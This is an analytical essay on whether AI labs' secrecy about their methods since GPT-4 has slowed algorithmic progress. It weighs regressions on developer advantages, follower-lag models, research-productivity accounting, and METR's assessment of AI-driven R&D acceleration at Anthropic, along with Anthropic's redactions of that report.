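**Staff.** Many of the leading American labs are in California, where most noncompete agreements are unenforceable. In mid-2025, Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on o1. Meta's main model that spring, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.5 on the October 2025 edition of the ECI, 7 points below o1, which had come out four months before it. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, scored 155.1 on the May 2026 edition, only 2.6 points below the best model available when it was released in April 2026. Meta also spent far more on chips during that year, so hiring can't explain all of the improvement. Nobody has measured how much of a lab's progress comes from hiring.

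In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's launch, a leak described it as a sparse model. Google researchers had already published the sparse design, known as a mixture of experts, so rivals mostly learned from the leak that it had worked at the largest scale. Knowing that can still save a lab a lot of money, because testing an idea at full size is the most expensive part of the work. Few such leaks become public, and outsiders can't tell how many details pass between labs in private.

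**Training on rivals' outputs.** In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. DeepSeek later said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data probably included some text written by AI. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, passes on the model's abilities but not the method used to build it, so it does little to help a follower overtake the model it copied.

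Distillation may also explain why open models are further behind on cyber skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The site suggested distillation as a possible reason in its headline. Closed models often refuse to help with cyber attacks, so a lab distilling them would learn little about these tasks from their answers. Before Kimi K3, CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

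**Open publication.** Closed labs can read the papers of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other open developers for free. The DeepSeek-V3 paper of December 2024 is the best example. Epoch AI singled out three techniques in it:

- multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text, so that it needs less memory;
- an improved mixture of experts;
- multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

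With these techniques, DeepSeek built the best open base model of its time using about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, the next best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could try them within days, but DeepSeek could not read about theirs. Secrecy therefore hurts the closed labs less than the open ones, as long as some capable developers keep publishing.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that American developers had adopted Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and that Chinese developers made extensive use of American open models. The Chinese models rarely appeared in patent documents, which suggests that these models spread less freely once a company had a product to sell. But a lab doesn't learn how to build the next model by adopting a finished one, so these findings are better evidence of access to AI than of the spread of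 methods.

### Estimating the value of a lab's secrets

If unpublished methods stayed private and mattered a great deal, some labs would consistently get more from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used the equation

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

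Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ measures progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν measures a particular developer's advantage, and ε covers what is specific to the model. The estimate of β is 0.789. Raising y by x has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(x/β), so a developer with ν = 0.789 needs a tenth of the compute to get the same score as one with ν = 0.

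Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the differences between models and the developer's identity explained 14%, while almost half were specific to individual models. Even among one developer's models, the most efficient tenth were at least 41 times as efficient at turning compute into scores as the least efficient tenth. Such large differences would be unlikely if a lab had a reliable private method. The researchers still concluded that private methods matter, and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

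Their estimates for individual developers are less useful for judging closed labs. Converted into compute savings relative to small developers, the published coefficients give 13× for xAI, 10× for OpenAI and 9× for Anthropic, against 7× for Alibaba's Qwen, 5× for Meta and 2.3× for DeepSeek. The three closed labs rank above the other three, as expected if they held valuable secrets. But OpenAI's 95% interval runs from 0.2× to more than 500×. Only 16 of the 809 models have compute figures based on outside guesses, and these are mostly closed models. The largest advantages, about 60×, belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, which released small open-weight models.

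Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so private methods could have mattered little there. This result depends on comparing GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, and on a guess that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores is about 60 times lower, and the remark by OpenAI's chief system architect suggests a figure about 20 times lower. If the guess was too high, better methods produced some of the improvement that they credit to compute. They still found that compute mattered most when they left out the guessed figures, but that removed most of the closed frontier models.

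Their coefficients are consistent with shared ideas drying up. Compared with models from before October 2023, shared progress was equivalent to 7.8 times as much compute for models released between October 2023 and June 2024, and 7.5 times as much for models released between July 2024 and March 2025. Developers as a group therefore made no measurable shared gain between the two later periods, at about the time when secrecy should have begun to have an effect.

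However, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out progress at the old rate. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the real gain could have been as much as 3.5×, while the old rate of 2.8× a year would have produced about 2.2× over nine months. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, where labs made much of their progress in late 2024 and early 2025. Their measure of shared progress therefore excludes DeepSeek's R1 paper, one of the most important publications of the period.

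### Keeping pace on a smaller budget

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a way to see how much followers must be learning or spending to stay so close. They compare a frontier developer that increases its training budget with a follower that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips, which improve 1.36-fold a year, and better methods, which improve 2.8-fold. Only the frontier developer also triples its spending each year. The follower then moves along the same path at

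ln(1.36 × 2.8) ÷ ln(1.36 × 2.8 × 3.0) = 0.55

times the frontier's speed, so it falls behind by a further 5.4 months every year. If both had started level at GPT-4's release in March 2023, the follower would have been 17 months behind by May 2026. If secrecy also cut the follower's yearly gain from better methods to 2.3×, the lag would have been 20 months.

The measured lag was four to six months, so open developers must have raised their spending, learned from the frontier, or both. DeepSeek's training compute grew from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro 16 months later, about 2.2× a year. That is less than half the 5× annual trend for the largest runs, although the best closed models have not always been the largest. Extra spending probably explains part of the short lag, and borrowed ideas or outputs probably explain much of the rest.

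Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes shared methods. A lab could keep its data or algorithms to itself, or develop methods that only work with its own combination of models, chips and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). They cite *Just a wrapper?*, a June 2026 essay by Gundlach and three colleagues, for the last possibility. Such methods are harder to copy, because a rival that learned one would still need the rest of the system. If labs now get more of their gains this way, secrecy could become more effective even if staff moved between labs as often as before.

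### What leaky secrecy does to the test

If methods have continued to spread, steady progress after 2023 shows that the secrecy labs actually achieved slowed progress little, but not how much effective secrecy would slow it. The five-lab example can show the difference. Suppose two of a lab's four rivals still publish, so that 90% of those two rivals' findings reach the lab, and the other two withhold their methods. The table uses λ = 0.5, as before, and compares each case with one in which all four rivals publish.

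| Rivals' behaviour | Research effort the lab can draw on | Slowdown in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two publish; half of the other two's findings leak out | 3.8 units | 9% |
| Two publish; a tenth of the other two's findings leak out | 3.0 units | 19% |
| None publishes; a tenth of their findings leak out | 1.4 units | 45% |

The first case may be closest to the years since 2023, and no available measurement could detect a 9% slowdown. The difference between that case and the worst one is mostly whether the open developers keep publishing, which the closed labs don't control.

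Secrecy might also mainly slow the leader's rivals. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how competitors break records depending on whether they can see the best existing solution. In the model, anyone can improve a disclosed solution one piece at a time. If the leader keeps its solution secret, only the leader can make these small improvements, and rivals need a larger, rarer leap to beat it. OpenAI's long hold on the ECI record fits this pattern, though its large supply of compute would also explain it.

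Some open developers have already become more selective about what they release. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models but later offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba also offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, while continuing to release smaller Qwen models. A developer that withholds parameters can still publish its methods, but OpenAI withheld parameters first and methods later.

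## Whether rising investment and AI assistance hide a slowdown

Even if rivals learned many of the withheld methods, secrecy could have made the labs' research less efficient, and the labs could have compensated by putting more resources into it. They have hired researchers, bought chips for experiments and, more recently, given part of the research to AI. Steady progress that took much more effort would be a kind of slowdown, but it would not appear in benchmark scores or task lengths.

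### How fast the inputs have grown

The cost of the largest training runs is the easiest input to estimate. Training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 on Epoch AI's trend, and the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.36× a year, so spending on the largest runs must have grown about 5 ÷ 1.36, or 3.7× a year. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth, 4× to 6×, implies that spending grew 2.9× to 4.4× a year. Cottier and colleagues found slower growth, 2.4× a year, because their series starts in 2016, before labs began spending heavily on language models.

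A final training run mostly applies methods that a lab already has. Labs find new methods through experiments, and no lab publishes how much compute its experiments use each year. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's total computing power, which includes the chips that serve customers. It grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

Growth in research staff is even harder to measure, because labs don't publish yearly counts of their researchers. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, but a single estimate doesn't show how fast staffing grew.

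Revenue is only a rough guide to how much the labs can spend on developing models, because much of it pays for serving customers and labs also spend investors' money. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8× in 2026. Growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, because its revenue had been growing at about 10× a year and OpenAI's at 3× to 4×.

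| Input | Growth | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training runs | About 3.7× a year since 2020 | Recent closed models |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 4× a year, 2023–2025 | The share used for experiments |
| Revenue of frontier companies | 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 | The share spent on research |
| Research staff | No public series | Yearly counts for every leading lab |

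A doubling of research effort each year is a cautious assumption. If chips and staff matter equally, so that effort is the square root of the product of chips and staff, a lab that quadrupled its chips in a year and hired nobody would double its effort. Labs have hired, so the true rate is probably higher, unless they moved a large share of their chips from research to serving customers.

### What the extra effort should have bought

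Research productivity is the progress in algorithmic efficiency a lab makes per unit of research effort. If effort doubles and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

Part of that fall is unsurprising. In the five-lab model, with λ at 0.5, doubling effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. If progress doesn't speed up at all when effort doubles, it runs at 1 ÷ 1.41 = 71% of the expected rate, a 29% shortfall.

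The gap widens every year that effort doubles and progress stays flat. The table starts from the pre-2023 rate of 2.8× a year.

| Years of doubling | Research effort | Expected yearly gain in efficiency | Share missing if the gain stays at 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.8× | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.3× | 29% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.8× | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 18× | 65% |

These expected gains are plausible next to the estimates for 2023 to 2025, which ranged from 6× a year at the frontier to about 20× for catch-up progress. But this is weak evidence that labs got roughly the gains their investment should have produced. The later estimates include gains from reasoning training that the 2.8× baseline leaves out, and their intervals are wide enough to include both a flat rate and an 18-fold one. The accounting shows how large a loss could go unnoticed, but nobody can yet fill in the last column with measurements.

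The result also depends on λ. If λ is 0.25, doubling effort should speed up progress by only 19%, so flat progress would mean that 16% of the expected progress was missing. If λ is 1, half would be missing after one year.

### Harder ideas or hidden ones

A shortfall could have causes other than secrecy. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked, including farming, medicine and computer chips. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

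Chips give a rough idea of how much of the AI gap ordinary diminishing returns could explain. Effort on chips rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, over some 43 years. Transistor counts doubled every two years, so effort rose by about 0.19 doublings for each doubling of transistors. Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8× a year, or about 1.5 doublings. If ideas about AI became harder to find with each doubling at the same rate as ideas about chips, a lab would need 22% more effort each year to keep its rate of progress steady.

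A lab that doubled its effort would then have 2 ÷ 1.22 = 1.64 times as much effort left over. With λ at 0.5, its progress should speed up by 28% a year instead of 41%, and a flat rate of progress would fall 22% short of the expected rate instead of 29%. So diminishing returns as strong as those in chips would explain only a small part of the gap. But AI is a much younger field than semiconductors, and its easy ideas may be running out faster or slower than those in chips.

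Secrecy and harder ideas would leave different traces.

| Evidence | If labs lose most from secrecy | If ideas are getting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Productivity drops after 2022, then levels off | Productivity falls steadily, both before and after 2023 |
| Who loses | Mainly small labs and followers | Every lab, the leader included |
| Type of method | Progress slows most on topics that labs withhold, such as selecting data | Progress slows on published and withheld topics alike |
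| Repeated work | Several labs pay for the same discovery | Each discovery takes more experiments, whoever makes it |

Timing is the most useful of these because the five-lab model limits how much secrecy can slow progress. If labs went from sharing 90% of their useful findings to sharing none, each lab would draw on 1 unit of effort instead of 4.6, and algorithmic progress would run at (1 ÷ 4.6)^0.5, or 47% of its old rate, a one-time loss of 53%. If effort doubles each year while progress stays flat, the gap between actual and expected progress passes 53% in a little over two years. If the gap kept widening after that, it would need another cause.

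Open-weight developers stayed roughly three to seven months behind the frontier, which suggests that secrecy isn't the main cause of any slowdown. Mertens and colleagues found that developers made no measurable shared gain after mid-2024, which fits either explanation. Comparing the two directly would require yearly data on the labs' research effort, starting before 2023, which the labs haven't published.

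### When secrecy attracts the money

Secrecy may have caused some of the growth in research effort if, as Schumpeter's argument implies, investors put more money into models that rivals can't easily copy. The accounting so far assumes that this growth would have happened anyway.

Suppose that research effort doubled over some period, but would have grown only 1.5× if labs had kept publishing. Secrecy then raised effort to 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times what it would have been. In the five-lab example, each lab draws on 3 units of effort under secrecy and 4.6 under publication. The extra money raises the 3 units to 4, so algorithmic progress is 7% slower than under publication instead of 19% slower.

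Both percentages are correct. The secrecy tax is still 19%, because it compares the same effort with and without publication. Overall, secrecy slows the field by 7%, a loss that no available series could detect. Subtracting the whole rise in investment, as if secrecy had nothing to do with it, measures the tax and overstates the harm.

The five labs must increase their research by 53% to make up for the loss from secrecy. Doubling every year for three years increases it eightfold. Secrecy would therefore offset the loss if it caused about a fifth of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

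The timing suggests that demand for AI attracted more investment than secrecy did. The rush into AI followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. Hegde and colleagues also found that firms raised their research spending slightly when the law made them publish sooner, although those firms had patents to protect them. However, Todd attributes the low price of AI, relative to its value, to fierce competition from open-source models. If publication strengthened this competition, labs would have less revenue to spend on compute. Both effects are hard to quantify because nobody has seen the same investors choose between open and closed labs with equally good models.

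### AI as a research input

AI tools are another input, which the older measures of staff and chips leave out. They write code, analyse results and increasingly run experiments. In the five-lab model, they raise a lab's own effort, as hiring does.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up individual workers are poor. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. METR (2026) called the data from a later trial only very weak evidence about how much the gain had grown. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Its researchers still thought it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

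Respondents to a METR (2026) survey gave larger numbers. They said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4× to 2×, depending on how METR asked, and its speed by 3×. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026. METR listed reasons to doubt answers of this size.

If the 1.3× estimate is right and AI helped with every part of research equally, algorithmic progress in early 2025 would have been 14% faster with λ at 0.5, and effective compute would have grown about 6% faster. That would nearly offset the 8% loss in the five-lab example. These gains are upper limits, since AI tools don't give a lab more chips to run experiments on, and the tools were weaker in 2023 and 2024. AI assistance could therefore have hidden a small slowdown by 2025, but not a severe one in the two years after GPT-4.

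The claims from inside the labs are much bigger. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reported that the company's staff each merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

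The dispute is about how far code can replace other work. If a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and the two have to keep pace with each other, even instant coding could at most double total output, code included. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that people now use code to replace other work or that much of the new code is worth little. A reader who replied to Kwa described something like the second case. With AI, the reader could test more product ideas, more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

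In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, examined an even stronger claim, that the model Claude Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its employees could work four times as fast. Redwood Research judged this very unlikely.

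### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No outsider had measured a lab's pace of progress from the inside until METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's data and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

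The assessment's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

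The estimate depends heavily on the choices behind it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives the result for all developers combined.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
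|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7× |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9× (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7× because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training of these three models finished between July and October. With public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump above an unchanged trend. That is harder to argue now that the later models have kept to the faster pace.

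METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant rather than a replacement. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

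### Was Anthropic's earlier pace unusually slow?

METR listed a slow baseline period among the reasons it might be overestimating the speed-up, because slow earlier growth makes later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

The public ECI record supports the caveat. Anthropic held the record in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and regained it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. OpenAI and Google held it in between. Anthropic's best model therefore gained as much as the record did over the two years. If it fell behind early in that period, its score must have risen faster than the record later.

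A small lag behind the record in the middle of the period changes the measured speed-up a lot. The record rose about 16 points a year from June 2024 to October 2025, when it stood at 150.3, and 18 a year from then to June 2026, a speed-up of about 1.2×. If Anthropic's best model had been 5 points below the record in October 2025, with the same starting and final scores, its growth would have gone from 12 points a year to 26, a speed-up of 2.2×.

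The 5 points are an assumption, and METR's data run four months further and include unreleased models. But the 1.4× that METR found for all developers together fits this pattern. METR suggested the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are. Part of the 1.9× is probably Anthropic catching up after OpenAI's early lead in reasoning models, so I would trust the field-wide figure more as a guide to the frontier.

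The speed-up could also be temporary. An essay on METR's earlier data, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes recent fast growth to labs scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a large share of compute. METR's finding on compute counts against this explanation at Anthropic. Its researchers also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

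### How much slowdown AI could hide

If the pace of progress nearly doubled without faster growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve much faster. In the five-lab example, effective compute grows by ln 3 + ln 5 = 2.71 a year, of which algorithmic efficiency contributes 1.10. Multiplying the total by 1.9 gives 5.15. If compute still contributes 1.61, efficiency has to contribute 3.54, a gain of about 34× a year instead of 3×. With λ at 0.5, that takes about ten times the research effort.

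| Overall speed-up | Yearly gain in efficiency that it requires | Research effort, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 7× | 3 times |
| 1.5× | 12× | 5 times |
| 1.9× | 34× | 10 times |

METR had thought a marked speed-up unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on compute. A tenfold rise in effort is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain per researcher. Either λ is well above 0.5, the benchmark scores exaggerate the gain, or progress no longer tracks effective compute as it did. The scores could well exaggerate the gain, because the index covers tasks with checkable answers.

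Whatever the cause, a speed-up this large would make the loss from secrecy hard to detect. If secrecy had slowed Anthropic by 8%, the same effort under publication would have given about 2.1× instead of 1.9×, and both are well inside METR's interval.

Subtracting AI's contribution can't show whether the rest of progress slowed, because the result depends too much on how large the AI speed-up was. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, everything else supplied 0.18. Doubling the other research effort each year, with nothing lost to secrecy or harder ideas, would have supplied about 0.24 over the 16 months between the midpoints of METR's two periods. The shortfall of 0.06 is about the size of the predicted loss, but everything else would have supplied only 0.06 if the true speed-up was 1.3×, a large shortfall, and 0.40 if it was 3×, a surplus. Both of METR's periods also fall after the GPT-4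 report, so even an exact answer would not show what changed in 2023.

AI assistance may also change which labs lose the most from secrecy. If the best models stay inside the labs that built them, those labs gain more research effort than their rivals do, and in the five-lab model larger labs lose less from secrecy.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that took the report as a sign of very rapid progress ahead. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts, which Anthropic described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts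 and details of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially unwise and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

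McCandlish's statement is the clearest from inside a leading lab that its unpublished knowledge would speed up its rivals. If he is right, secrecy is slowing those rivals down. His statement is weak evidence of how much, because he did not say how much faster they would go, and a company about to sell shares to the public has reason to guard information whether or not competitors already know it.

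Secrecy also limited what the public could learn about the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. Brinsa adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's public statement that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

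METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and they did not test the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from the company. METR had a colleague review that person's work. It also conceded that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

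METR's record gives some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's previous risk report, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR now credits AI with most of a doubling in pace, after seeing data that it could not publish. Those data include the one series missing from the productivity accounting, a lab's own record of algorithmic efficiency over time. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks, but did not say whether it would include that series.
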